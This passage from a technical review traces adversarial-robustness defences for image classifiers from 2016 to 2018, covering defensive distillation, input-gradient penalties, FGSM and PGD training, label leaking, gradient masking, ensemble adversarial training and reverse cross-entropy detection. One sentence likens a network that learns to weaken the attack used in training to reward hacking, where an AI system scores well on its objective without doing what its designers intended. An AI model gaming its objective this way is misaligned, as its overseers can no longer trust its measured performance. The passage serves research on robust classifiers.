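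They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA again succeeded less often as the temperature rose, but the average L2 distance to an adversarial example was uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). If a higher temperature had made the networks less sensitive, this distance should have grown. The experiment covered only MNIST, so it doesn't explain the larger distances on CIFAR-10.

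An attacker can also avoid using the distilled network's gradient by making adversarial examples on another network. Carlini and Wagner made them on an ordinary MNIST network and required the wrong class to lead by a chosen margin κ. Nearly all of these examples worked against another ordinary network once κ reached about 20. Distillation made transfer somewhat harder, but the success rate against a distilled network still reached 100% at κ = 40.

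Saturation doesn't fully explain why FGSM fails against distilled networks. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also stopped FGSM examples. Carlini and Wagner found that FGSM still failed after they restored the gradient by dividing the logits by T, and they couldn't explain why. This is weak evidence of robustness, though, because the targeted form of FGSM they used reached a random target class on an ordinary MNIST network only 42% of the time, even with a free choice of step size. A version with many small steps always succeeded.

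*Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that attackers could evade the original defensive distillation method and proposed a variant intended to correct its failures. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* notes that defensive distillation can be seen as gradient masking.

### Penalising the input gradient

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, added the squared length of the input gradient to the training loss:

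L(θ, x, y) + λ‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖₂²

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea dates from 1992, when Drucker and Le Cun used a similar penalty, called double backpropagation, to improve accuracy on new data. FGSM training approximates a related penalty on the gradient's L1 norm, but this method includes the gradient explicitly in the loss.

The training procedure therefore has to differentiate through a gradient. For each batch, the computer runs the images forward to obtain the loss, then backward to obtain the input gradient. It squares and adds the gradient's components, multiplies the sum by λ and adds the result to the loss. It then differentiates this total with respect to the weights. The penalty's contribution for each weight θₖ is

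2λ Σᵢ (∂L/∂xᵢ) · (∂²L/∂θₖ∂xᵢ)

The second factor measures how changing the weight would alter the input gradient. In the experiments, computing these second derivatives slightly more than doubled the time per training batch. Adversarial training nearly tripled it because it processed both the clean and altered images.

Papernot and colleagues considered and rejected double backpropagation in 2015. They argued that it slows training, that small derivatives are hard to achieve, and that the penalty controls the network only very close to the training images.

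Ross and Doshi-Velez tested the gradient penalty on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers, which they converted to greyscale) and notMNIST (images of letters in many fonts). They trained the same small convolutional network on each dataset in four ways: normally, with distillation at T = 50, with FGSM training at ε = 0.3, and with the gradient penalty. They chose the penalty weight λ that gave the best validation accuracy on FGSM examples made on other networks, as long as the network kept at least 97% of its accuracy on clean images.

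They then made FGSM examples on each network and tested each set on all four networks. The penalised network was the most resistant to examples from other networks when the perturbation was large. The adversarially trained network sometimes did slightly better at perturbations up to ε = 0.3, the strength used in its training. But the penalised network appeared vulnerable to FGSM examples made on itself, and these fooled the other networks just as well. Combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best results on SVHN, except that examples made on a penalised network still fooled every model.

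By contrast, when FGSM attacked the distilled network on MNIST and notMNIST, it usually found a zero gradient, so most of its adversarial examples were unaltered images that did not fool the network. When Ross and Doshi-Velez used examples generated from a different network, the distilled network did no better than an undefended one, and often did worse.

A small change to FGSM also worked. Instead of raising the loss for the correct class, the targeted version takes one step that lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class. With two classes, the gradient of that loss is (1 − p)∇ₓg. Since p is almost zero in a distilled network, the factor 1 − p is almost 1, and the full slope of the enlarged logits comes through. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that these gradients were enormous, and the distilled network was as vulnerable as the others. (Carlini and Wagner had reported vanishing gradients even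 with a target class. The difference may lie in the software: a program that rounds a probability to zero before taking its logarithm can lose the gradient, while one that computes the two steps together can keep it.)

### The tests with many steps

The results against iterative attacks are harder to interpret. Ross and Doshi-Velez used JSMA and a targeted gradient sign attack with many steps, but decided that accuracy was no longer a useful measure because the attacks on the penalised network changed the images so much. An altered 0 might really look like a 6, and it seemed wrong to count classifying it as a 6 as a mistake.

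Eleven people each looked at 30 altered images and named the most and second most plausible labels for each. The first two columns of results show how often they chose the attacker's target as the most plausible label. The other two show how often they found the network's mistake reasonable, counting images they couldn't recognise as anything.

| Network | MNIST, people fooled | SVHN, people fooled | MNIST, mistake reasonable | SVHN, mistake reasonable |
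|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0% | 40.0% | 26.0% | 63.3% |
| Distilled | 0.0% | 1.7% | 23.5% | 25.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 16.4% | 46.3% | 41.8% | 81.5% |

Ross and Doshi-Velez took this as evidence that the penalty is a credible defence against both attacks. The results suggest that an attacker had to make more meaningful changes to fool the penalised network, as we would expect if it was less sensitive to faint noise. But the study was small, and the differences in reasonable mistakes between the ordinary and penalised networks had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08. The study also used a different form of the penalty and shorter training, which made the ordinary network more robust than in the main experiments.

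A more serious problem is that the study didn't measure robust accuracy for small perturbations. In one demonstration, the iterative attack took 15 steps at ε = 0.1. If each step could move a pixel by 0.1, the attack could turn a black pixel white in 10 steps. An attack that large shows what the network has learned about the shapes of digits, but not how many images it still classifies correctly after a change that people would barely notice.

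### What the two methods do to the loss

A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose an ordinary two-class network has a logit gap of 6 in favour of the correct class, and a perturbation lowers the gap by 7. The table compares this network with one whose logits are 20 times larger, as after distillation at T = 20, and with a truly smoother one that has half the slope.

| Network | Gap before | Gap after | Loss before | Loss after |
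|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | −1 | 0.0025 | 1.31 |
| Logits 20 times larger | 120 | −20 | about 10⁻⁵² | 20 |
| Half the slope | 6 | 2.5 | 0.0025 | 0.08 |

Enlarging the logits flattens the loss around the image but makes it much steeper beyond the decision boundary. The same perturbation still succeeds, and the network is now extremely confident in its wrong answer. Halving the slope instead keeps the answer correct. Ross and Doshi-Velez saw both extremes in their distilled networks, where the gradient of the ordinary loss vanished for most images but was so large for some that the average was higher than for any other training method.

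The saturation argument therefore applies directly to defensive distillation. In principle, it could also apply to a gradient penalty, which acts on the gradient of the loss. For logistic regression, that gradient contains the factor p, the probability of the wrong class, and the penalty is λp²‖w‖₂². Training can reduce the penalty by shrinking the weights or by making the classifier so confident that p is close to zero, as in the 100-input classifier with enlarged weights.

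This shortcut greatly increases the penalty on misclassified training images. If the 100-input classifier, with its original weights, scores an image 0.5 in favour of the wrong class, the penalty is about 0.39λ. With weights 100 times larger, p is almost 1 and the penalty is about 10,000λ. A network that fits every training image avoids this increase, so the formula alone doesn't rule out saturation in a large network.

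The measurements suggest that Ross and Doshi-Velez's penalised networks did not saturate. They gave the wrong classes higher probabilities than the other networks did, and their gradients for the correct class and for a target class were of similar size. In a distilled network, the gradients for the correct class vanished and those for a target class exploded. The penalised networks also resisted examples made on other networks better than examples made with their own gradients. If those gradients had been useless to an attacker, we would expect the examples from other networks to be more effective.

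That still leaves the objection that the penalty controls the network only near the training images. Weng and colleagues' guarantee depends on the steepest slope within the chosen distance of an image, while the penalty measures the slope only at the image itself. A network could have a low penalty because its slope is gentle at the image, yet be steep a short distance away, and a single FGSM step computed at the image could miss the steep part.

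## 2016–2018: Why FGSM-trained models passed their own test

FGSM training has a related weakness. It lowers the loss at the image itself and at the end of one FGSM step, but doesn't check other perturbations within the budget. Early tests with FGSM couldn't reveal this problem. It became visible when Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, moved from small images to ImageNet and also tested their network with many-step attacks.

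### One-step training on ImageNet

They trained Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, on batches of 32 images. In each batch they replaced 16 images with adversarial versions made on the current network, and gave these a lower weight in the loss:

Loss = ( Σ L(clean images) + 0.3 · Σ L(altered images) ) / (16 + 0.3 · 16)

Altered images therefore made up half of each batch but carried about 23% of the weight. Each batch had to mix altered and unaltered images because the network used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using averages over the whole batch. When Kurakin and colleagues fixed the budget ε, the network became robust only at that value, so they drew a new ε for each image, between 0 and 16 out of 255, with small values more likely.

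They also compared several ways of taking the single step. FGSM raises the loss for the correct class. One variant uses the class that the network predicts instead. Others lower the loss for a wrong class, which can be random or the one the network considers least likely:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL))

where y_LL is the least likely class. The table gives top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's first choice is right, partway through training. The attack is FGSM with ε = 8/255.

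| Altered images used in training | Clean images | FGSM images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 37.9% |
| FGSM, correct class | 74.9% | 85.3% |
| FGSM, predicted class | 76.4% | 40.9% |
| Step towards a random class | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| Step towards the least likely class | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| Random changes of +ε or −ε | 76.5% | 35.0% |

They chose the step towards the least likely class for their main experiments. At ε = 8/255, the results were:

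| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Ten small steps towards the least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Ten small FGSM steps | 26.4% | 23.5% |

In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, the adversarially trained network was almost as accurate against one-step attacks as on clean images. It failed almost completely against ten steps towards the least likely class, and did slightly worse than the ordinary network against ten FGSM steps. The networks used in the ten-step tests had slightly less training. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on many-step examples, but this brought no benefit. They suggested that such training might need much larger networks.

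FGSM training still seemed to offer some protection against black-box attackers, because many-step examples transferred poorly. At ε = 16/255, FGSM examples that fooled one ordinary network fooled another 47–59% of the time, while examples made with many steps towards the least likely class transferred only 9–15% of the time. An attacker without the weights would have to rely mainly on one-step examples, which the trained network seemed to resist. This argument assumed that the one-step result was sound and that the attacker could copy only ordinary networks, and later experiments undermined both assumptions.

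### Label leaking

In the first table, the network trained on FGSM examples was more accurate under attack than on clean images. The gap remained after full training, when accuracy was 76.6% on clean images and between 86.2% and 88.7% on FGSM images, depending on ε. At the highest figure, the attack must have corrected the network's predictions on at least 12.1% of all test images, more than half of the 23.4% that the network misclassified without the attack.

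Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, and the step is so simple and predictable that a network can recover the label from the pattern it leaves. For example, with two classes, A and B, let g be A's logit minus B's. The loss gradient is a negative multiple of ∇ₓg if the correct label is A, and a positive multiple if it is B. FGSM keeps only the gradient's signs, so the change it makes for one label is exactly the reverse of the change for the other. A network can therefore use the added pattern to give the correct answer without recognising what is in the picture.

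"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" counts a label as leaked if the network classifies an adversarial image correctly when the attacker used the true label to create it, but incorrectly when the attacker did not. The paper reports up to 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits for the adversarially trained MNIST network of 2014. Adversarial examples caused far more errors than that, which explains why nobody had noticed the leaks.

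Their remedy was to compute the step without the true label. For testing, they recommended using the network's predicted class or the least likely class instead. With the least likely class in both training and testing, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 72.0–73.4% on altered ones, so the attack no longer raised accuracy. But if the network classifies an image correctly, the predicted class is the true class, and FGSM takes the same step as before. Using the predicted class stops the attack from correcting mistakes without making it any better at causing them.

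Leaving the true label out of the attack used in training doesn't always prevent the effect either. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay, 2017) trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 using only steps towards the least likely class. The network classified 92.3% of clean images correctly and 95.2% of FGSM images at ε = 16/255. A many-step version of FGSM with ε of only 4/255 cut its accuracy to 9.2%.

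To find out why, Na and colleagues took a smaller network trained in the same way and compared the input gradient at each clean image with the gradient at its FGSM version. For steps of roughly 1/255 to 3/255, the two gradients were slightly negatively correlated, so an attacker who continued in the original direction would tend to lower the loss again. This fits the 110-layer network's accuracy under FGSM, which was 86.0% at ε = 2/255 and higher at 16/255. But it only partly explains label leaking, because accuracy can rise above the clean figure only if the network correctly classifies some images it had got wrong, and the loss on those images must fall below its starting value.

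### A loss that falls again before the step ends

Suppose t is the distance that an attacker has moved along the FGSM direction, and that the loss between t = 0 and t = ε is

L(t) = 8t(ε − t)/ε²

| Distance t | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8/ε |
| ε/4 | 1.5 | 4/ε |
| ε/2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3ε/4 | 1.5 | −4/ε |
| ε | 0 | −8/ε |

The gradient at the image correctly shows that the loss rises in this direction. A full step brings the loss to 0, whereas a straight line with the same slope would reach 8. Half a step brings it to 2. With two classes, a loss of 2 means the correct class has a probability of about 14%. The classifier is wrong everywhere between about 0.1ε and 0.9ε, yet an FGSM test counts the image as robust. An attack that starts at the image and takes steps of ε/4 reaches the top of the curve after two steps and stops there.

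FGSM training has nothing to correct in this case, because its objective averages the losses at t = 0 and t = ε, and both are zero. An explicit gradient penalty, calculated as the slope at the image multiplied by ε, would be 8. FGSM training is approximately equivalent to a gradient penalty for small steps, but that equivalence does not hold here.

Gomes (2022) measured similar curves on CIFAR-10 in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*. In networks with masked gradients, the average loss rose sharply very close to the image, then fell quickly as the step grew. One network, trained with FGSM at ε = 16/255, classified 71.0% of clean images and 88.5% of FGSM images correctly. PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.0%, as did AutoAttack at half the budget. An attack that doesn't use the network's gradients reduced it to 1.0%, which confirms that the adversarial examples existed. The reported accuracies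 are all multiples of 0.5%, so the test set was probably small, but the gap between the accuracy under FGSM and under the other attacks is too large for that to matter.

The ImageNet results are more complicated than the one-dimensional case. Kurakin and colleagues drew ε at random, so their training covered points all along the attack line, and the network's accuracy stayed between 73.5% and 74.5% against single-step attacks of any size from 2/255 to 16/255. But several small steps towards the least likely class, with a total change of at most 2/255 per pixel, reduced accuracy to 29.1%. Most of the adversarial examples must have lain off the line, in directions that the gradient at the clean image did not indicate.

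### How training can weaken the attack

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, gave a general account of this. One-step training minimises the loss at the point that FGSM reaches, and a flexible network can make that loss small in two very different ways. It can be robust, so that the loss is small throughout the budget. Or it can have an input gradient that leads FGSM to a harmless point, so that

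L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≪ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

The training loss is near zero in both cases. This is possible because the network's weights determine which altered image the attack produces, through the input gradient, as well as how the network classifies that image. Tramèr and colleagues compared this to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its formal objective without doing what its designers intended.

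Training can reach this state even though each weight update treats the altered image as fixed, and so doesn't directly optimise for a weaker attack. Once FGSM steps are harmless, the training loss is low and there is little pressure on the weights to change.

Tramèr and colleagues looked for signs of masking in the adversarially trained Inception v3 network from the 2016 experiments. On an ordinary Inception v3, one step towards the least likely class reached on average 19% of the loss that a many-step attack reached, compared with 7% on the trained network. They also compared the directions of one-step and many-step perturbations using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, and found that it fell from 0.13 to 0.02. Defensive distillation makes the gradient vanish, but here the gradient's average length was greater in the trained network (0.17) than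 in the ordinary one (0.10), so the masking came from a jagged loss rather than a flat one.

Transferred examples gave further evidence of masking. At ε = 16/256, the adversarially trained network misclassified 26.6% of one-step examples made on itself but 36.3% of those made on an ordinary Inception v4. The MNIST results of 2014 had shown the same pattern, but with a much smaller gap.

The examples made on the trained network were also weaker against other networks. Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of the examples made on an ordinary Inception v3 and 31.1% of those made on the trained one. Training had made the network's gradient less useful for creating adversarial examples, against other networks as well as itself. If the network had only learned to resist a particular kind of perturbation, its examples should have remained harmful to networks without that training.

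The masking did not depend on label leaking. The ImageNet networks trained on steps towards the least likely class, and Tramèr and colleagues used the predicted class in similar MNIST experiments. Removing the true label therefore prevents label leaking but leaves the masking in place.

### The random step before FGSM

If the loss is jagged close to the image, an attacker can move away from the image before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues proposed spending part of the budget, α, on a random step and the rest on an FGSM step:

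x′ = x + α · sign(random noise)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x′, y))

The attack still needs only one gradient. On ImageNet they used the version that steps towards the least likely class, with ε = 16/256 and α equal to half of that. The error rates were:

| Network | One step | Random step, then one step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Inception v3 | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
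| Adversarially trained Inception v3 | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The random step more than doubled the error of the trained Inception v3. It raised the error more than two gradient steps did, so for this network a random first step was more effective than one along the gradient at the clean image. That wasn't true of the larger Inception ResNet v2, although the random step still exposed a good deal of masking there.

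The new starting point explains most of the difference. The gradient step is also half as long, which could account for part of it, but when Kurakin and colleagues took a step of that length directly from the clean image, their network's error was only 25.5%.

The obvious fix was to train on random-step examples too. On MNIST, this gave more than 90% accuracy against the random-step attack but 18.0% against 20-step PGD, so the network was again robust mainly to the attack used in training.

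### Ensemble adversarial training

In ensemble adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues instead took some of the altered images from other networks with fixed weights. The network being trained can't make those images less harmful by changing its own gradient, so it has to classify them correctly.

For each batch, the procedure randomly picks either the current network or one of two or three ordinary networks trained beforehand. It then replaces half of the batch with one-step adversarial examples made on that network. The networks trained beforehand are fixed, so their gradients need to be computed only once.

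To test the result, they made adversarial examples on networks not used in the training, with 20 combinations of attack and source network. The last column gives the error under the most successful combination.

| Network and training | Clean error | Own one-step examples | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, one-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
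| Inception v3, ensemble of two others | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble of three others | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble of two others | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training reduced the worst transferred error by about seven points compared with one-step training, but slightly lowered clean accuracy. The error on the network's own examples rose, as expected if there was less masking. An attack with two gradient steps also became stronger than the random-step attack again. Adding a third outside network helped little, so the benefit seems to come mainly from using fixed sources rather than from their variety. The last column is still somewhat optimistic because it gives the error under one attack rather than all 20 combined.

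The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 defences in the opening round of a competition at NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. The organisers had deliberately picked easy images, and the network classified 97.9% of them correctly when they were not attacked. Most of the final entries built on this network. Accuracy varied widely between attacks, which the averages did not show. The eventual winner, which used a method for removing adversarial noise, dropped to 11.8% on some attacks. An entry that randomly altered images before passing them to the ensemble-trained network kept at least 53.6% against every attack submitted.

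These successes were against attackers who didn't have the weights. Tramèr and colleagues reported that their Inception v3 networks failed against white-box attacks that used many steps or a random first step, with error rates similar to those of networks given one-step training. Their theoretical guarantee for transferred attacks applies only if future attacks are not much stronger on average than those used in training.

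Na and colleagues found transferred attacks that were much stronger. On CIFAR-10, their ensemble-trained network kept 77.9% accuracy on many-step examples with ε = 16/255 from an ordinary network, but only 55.8% on those from another ensemble-trained network. An attacker who knows the defence can train such a network, so testing only with examples from ordinary networks overstates the defence's strength. Tramèr and colleagues had found no such weakness when transferring examples between two of their ImageNet networks, so the size of the effect may depend on the dataset and the attack. With access to the weights, a many-step attack with ε of only 4/255 reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 21.1%.

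### PGD training and the min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues still made training examples on the current network but used a stronger attack. They aimed to choose the weights that minimise the largest loss an attacker can cause within the budget, a min-max problem that Shaham and colleagues had already written down for one-step training. Solving it would give a guarantee. If the largest loss within the budget is below log 2, or about 0.69, the correct class has a probability above one half for every allowed perturbation, so no attack within the budget can succeed. An attack used in training gives only a lower bound on that maximum. In the one-dimensional example, FGSM gives 0 when the true value is 2, so the defender minimises the wrong quantity.

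Their experiments with many random starting points, described earlier, suggested that PGD usually comes close to the highest loss that a gradient-based attack can find. They also gave a reason to treat the altered image as fixed during the weight update. By Danskin's theorem, if the loss is smooth and a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

∇θ [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

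By Danskin's theorem, the weight gradient computed at the worst-case image is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't justify FGSM training when the FGSM step misses the maximum. It doesn't strictly apply to PGD training either, because ReLU networks aren't differentiable everywhere and PGD may stop at a local maximum. But the loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training, which suggests that the method works in practice.

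On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues ran seven PGD steps of 2/255 from a random point within 8/255 of each image, then trained the network only on the resulting images. This takes eight forward and backward passes per batch, four times as many as FGSM training without clean images. PGD training also needs a large network. In their experiments, a small network trained on PGD examples could end up giving the same answer for every image, even though it could learn to classify clean images normally.

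They then trained copies of a large CIFAR-10 network in three ways and tested them all with ε = 8/255:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | Random step, then FGSM | 7-step PGD | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network scores 39 points higher than the PGD-trained one against FGSM attacks, but against PGD attacks it scores lower than an undefended network. It is also more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images, the usual sign of label leaking.

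The random step, which had exposed the masking on ImageNet, made almost no difference here. A large drop in accuracy after a random step is therefore good evidence of masking, but the absence of a drop doesn't rule it out.

The same experiments showed that many-step examples can transfer well enough to threaten an FGSM-trained network, despite arguments to the contrary. The network's accuracy was 56.5% on PGD examples made on an ordinary network, but 0.0% on those made on a second FGSM-trained network with different initial random weights. Na and colleagues found a similar but smaller drop with one-step training, from 55.8% to 28.5%, at twice the perturbation budget.

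PGD training became the reference method because its robustness largely survived attacks with more steps, although 45.8% accuracy is far from secure. Its MNIST results are less informative, even though accuracy was much higher, at 89.3% under the strongest PGD test at ε = 0.3. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and Mądry and colleagues found that their network's first layer had learned to filter out small changes to dark pixels. Tramèr and colleagues obtained similar robustness without adversarial training by rounding every pixel to black or white before passing the image to an ordinary network, but nobody had a comparably simple method for colour photographs.

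FGSM training sometimes works. Mądry and colleagues noted that for small budgets the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD. One of the networks that Gomes trained with FGSM at ε = 8/255 kept 26.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 27.5% for a PGD-trained network. Another, trained at the same budget, had 0.0%. Its robustness had collapsed suddenly during training, a failure that researchers began to study closely in 2020.

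## 2017–2018: Reverse cross-entropy training

By 2017, defensive distillation had failed, and FGSM-trained networks were failing against many-step attacks. In *Robust Deep Learning via Reverse Cross-Entropy Training and Thresholding Test*, Pang, Du and Zhu (2017), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued that any classifier has a decision boundary, so a clever enough attacker will always find an image just across it. They proposed training the network so that a detector could recognise such images and the system could decline to classify them, rather than trying to classify every altered image correctly.

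Every classifier has a boundary, but a defence still works if the boundary lies further than ε from the images, so that argument proves less than they wanted. They also criticised gradient penalties on the grounds that a small gradient guarantees no protection against FGSM, which uses only the gradient's signs. This criticism holds for a masked gradient, but not for a network whose logits have actually become less sensitive.

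Pang and colleagues trained with reverse cross-entropy (RCE), a loss that is the limiting case of label smoothing. Label smoothing is a common training method that sets the correct class's label slightly below 1 and divides the remainder evenly among the wrong classes. Their method therefore belongs with the smoothing defences, although they did not call it gradient smoothing. RCE also changes the input gradient in a way that could mislead an attacker.

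### The reverse label

Cats are the fourth of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, so the ordinary label for a picture of a cat has a 1 in fourth place and 0 everywhere else. The reverse label has a 0 in fourth place and 1/9 everywhere else. With N classes, the RCE loss is the cross-entropy between the reverse label and the network's output:

L_RCE(x, y) = −(1/(N − 1)) · Σᵢ≠ᵧ log Fᵢ(x)

The reverse cross-entropy loss is lowest when the correct class gets a probability of 0 and all the wrong classes get the same probability. A network trained with this loss therefore gives the lowest probability to the correct class, and Pang and colleagues called such a network a "liar" classifier.

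They reached this loss by starting with ordinary cross-entropy and adding the RCE loss with a weight of λ. Minimising the sum is equivalent to training on a smoothed label that gives 1/(1 + λ) to the correct class and divides the rest evenly. For ten classes, the labels are:

| λ | Correct class | Each wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/9 | 0.9 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.056 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
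| Infinity | 0 | 0.111 |

With λ = 1/9, the labels are close to the fixed soft labels that gave Papernot and colleagues little protection in 2015. At λ = 9, the label contains no information, and for larger λ the correct class is distinguishable again because it has the lowest probability. RCE is therefore a mathematical limit of label smoothing, but smoothing labels slightly more would not produce it.

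Pang and colleagues took λ to the limit because they wanted the network to give the wrong classes equal probabilities while being fully confident in the correct class. A smoothed label with a finite λ limits that confidence, because a network that fits a label of 0.9 perfectly gives the correct class a probability of only 0.9. The reverse label avoids this conflict, as long as the network's answer is reversed afterwards.

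Research on mislabelled training data uses a different loss that is also called reverse cross-entropy. It swaps the label and the prediction in the cross-entropy formula, which gives −Σᵢ Fᵢ log yᵢ, and replaces the logarithm of zero with a fixed negative number. This loss is meant to limit the harm from wrong labels, not to even out the probabilities of the incorrect classes.

### Turning the answer round

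After training, the defender multiplies all the logits by −1 before applying the softmax:

F_R(x) = softmax(−Z(x))

The class that had the lowest probability now has the highest. Training takes about as long as usual because only the label and the final sign have changed.

Suppose a ten-class network has almost learned the reverse label for an image. It gives the correct class a probability of 0.001 and each wrong class 0.111. Negating the logits replaces each probability with its reciprocal, up to a common factor. The reciprocals are 1,000 for the correct class and about 9.01 for each wrong class, and they add up to about 1,081. Dividing by this total gives the final probabilities:

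| | Correct class | Each wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse label | 0 | 0.1111 |
| Output before negation | 0.001 | 0.1110 |
| Output after negation | 0.925 | 0.0083 |

An error of 0.001 before negation has become an error of 0.075. The conference version of the work, by Pang, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, gives general limits on this growth. Suppose no output before negation differs from the reverse label by more than r, and r is much smaller than 1/N. The paper's Theorem 2 states that, after negation:

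- no output differs from the ordinary label by more than r(N − 1)²;
- no two wrong classes differ from each other by more than 2r²(N − 1)².

With r = 0.001 and N = 10, these limits are 0.081 and 0.00016. The error of 0.075 is just inside the first limit. The detector depends on the second limit, 0.00016, which means that the probabilities of the wrong classes, about 0.0083 each, differ by at most 2%. With ordinary training, a network that gives the correct class 0.925 could give nearly all of the remaining 0.075 to a single wrong class.

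The derivatives of the two losses explain the difference. In ordinary training, the derivative of the loss with respect to a wrong class's logit equals that class's probability. Once the network is confident, these derivatives are all close to zero, so training hardly corrects the remaining differences between the wrong classes. With RCE, the derivative is the class's probability, computed before the logits are negated, minus 1/(N − 1), so it reaches zero only when the probability equals an equal share among the N − 1 wrong classes.

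The theorem is correct but narrow. It applies only to images on which the network has already learned the reverse label, and doesn't cover what happens when an attacker changes them. The factor (N − 1)² also makes its condition hard to meet when there are many classes. With ten classes, a probability of 0.001 for the correct class before negation became 0.925 afterwards. To reach 0.925 with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the probability before negation would have to be about 8 × 10⁻⁸. All of Pang and colleagues' main experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each.

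On those datasets, RCE hardly affected ordinary accuracy. Pang and colleagues trained ResNets, a widely used type of deep image classifier, with 32 and 56 layers. The share of test images that each network got wrong was:

| Network | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, RCE | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, RCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 0.38% | 0.29% | 7.13% | 7.02% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.36% | 0.32% | 6.49% | 6.60% |

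### Detecting unusual images

If clean images nearly always produce equal probabilities for the wrong classes, an image that doesn't is suspicious. Pang and colleagues measured this with the entropy of the wrong classes, which they called non-ME. Let ŷ be the class that the network predicts. Divide the probability of every other class by their total, so that they add up to 1, and call the results F̂ᵢ. Then

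non-ME(x) = −Σᵢ≠ŷ F̂ᵢ log F̂ᵢ

With ten classes, this is log 9 (about 2.20) when the nine remaining classes are equally likely, and 0 when one of them has all the remaining probability.

Suppose an attacker changes a picture of a cat just enough for a ten-class network to classify it as a dog. The network might assign a probability of 0.50 to "dog", 0.49 to "cat" and 0.01 to the other eight classes combined. "Cat" then has 98% of the probability not assigned to "dog", so the entropy over the nine classes other than "dog" is only 0.14. To raise it to the maximum of 2.20, the attacker must change the image further, until "cat" is no more likely than "frog" or "truck". At the decision boundary, "dog" and "cat" are equally likely, so the entropy can reach its maximum only if all ten classes have a probability of 0.1. A detector that also requires high confidence would reject that image.

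The 2017 version of the defence therefore combined the two measures. It multiplied the network's confidence by a number between 0 and 1 that fell as the entropy moved away from log 9, and returned "NOT SURE" if the product was below a threshold. Pang and colleagues tested it on a mixture of 10,000 clean images and 10,000 FGSM images. They expected it to work against other attacks because their analysis didn't depend on a particular one. But FGSM often stops close to the boundary, and the analysis doesn't rule out an attack that goes further.

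The 2018 version tested stronger attacks and relied mainly on a detector that Reuben Feinman and colleagues had proposed in 2017. Kernel density estimation measures how close an image is to the training images of the class that the network predicts. It doesn't compare pixels. It compares the values in the network's final hidden layer, h(x), from which the network computes its logits:

KDE(x) = (1/n) · Σₛ exp( −‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ² )

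The sum covers the n training images s of the predicted class, and σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution shrinks with distance. If the density is below a threshold, the detector rejects the image.

RCE training should make this detector more sensitive. The logits are a linear function of the final hidden layer, h(x), so requiring the nine wrong classes to have the same logit imposes eight linear equations on h(x). Clean images of a class therefore gather near a thin set of points, whereas ordinary training lets them spread through a larger region. As a result, an attacker has fewer normal-looking points to aim for in the RCE network.

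### What equal probabilities do to the gradient

Pang and colleagues presented the equal probabilities as a way to help the detector. The equal probabilities also affect an attacker who follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. Pang and colleagues did not report this effect, but it follows from the formulas, as derived below.

Let U = −Z be the negated logits and pᵢ the final probabilities. The input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

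∇ₓL = −Σᵢ≠ᵧ pᵢ (∇ₓUᵧ − ∇ₓUᵢ)

Each term is the direction that helps one wrong class overtake the correct one, weighted by that class's probability. In an ordinary network, the closest competitor usually has the largest weight. If all the wrong classes are equally likely, each has the weight (1 − pᵧ)/(N − 1), and the formula becomes

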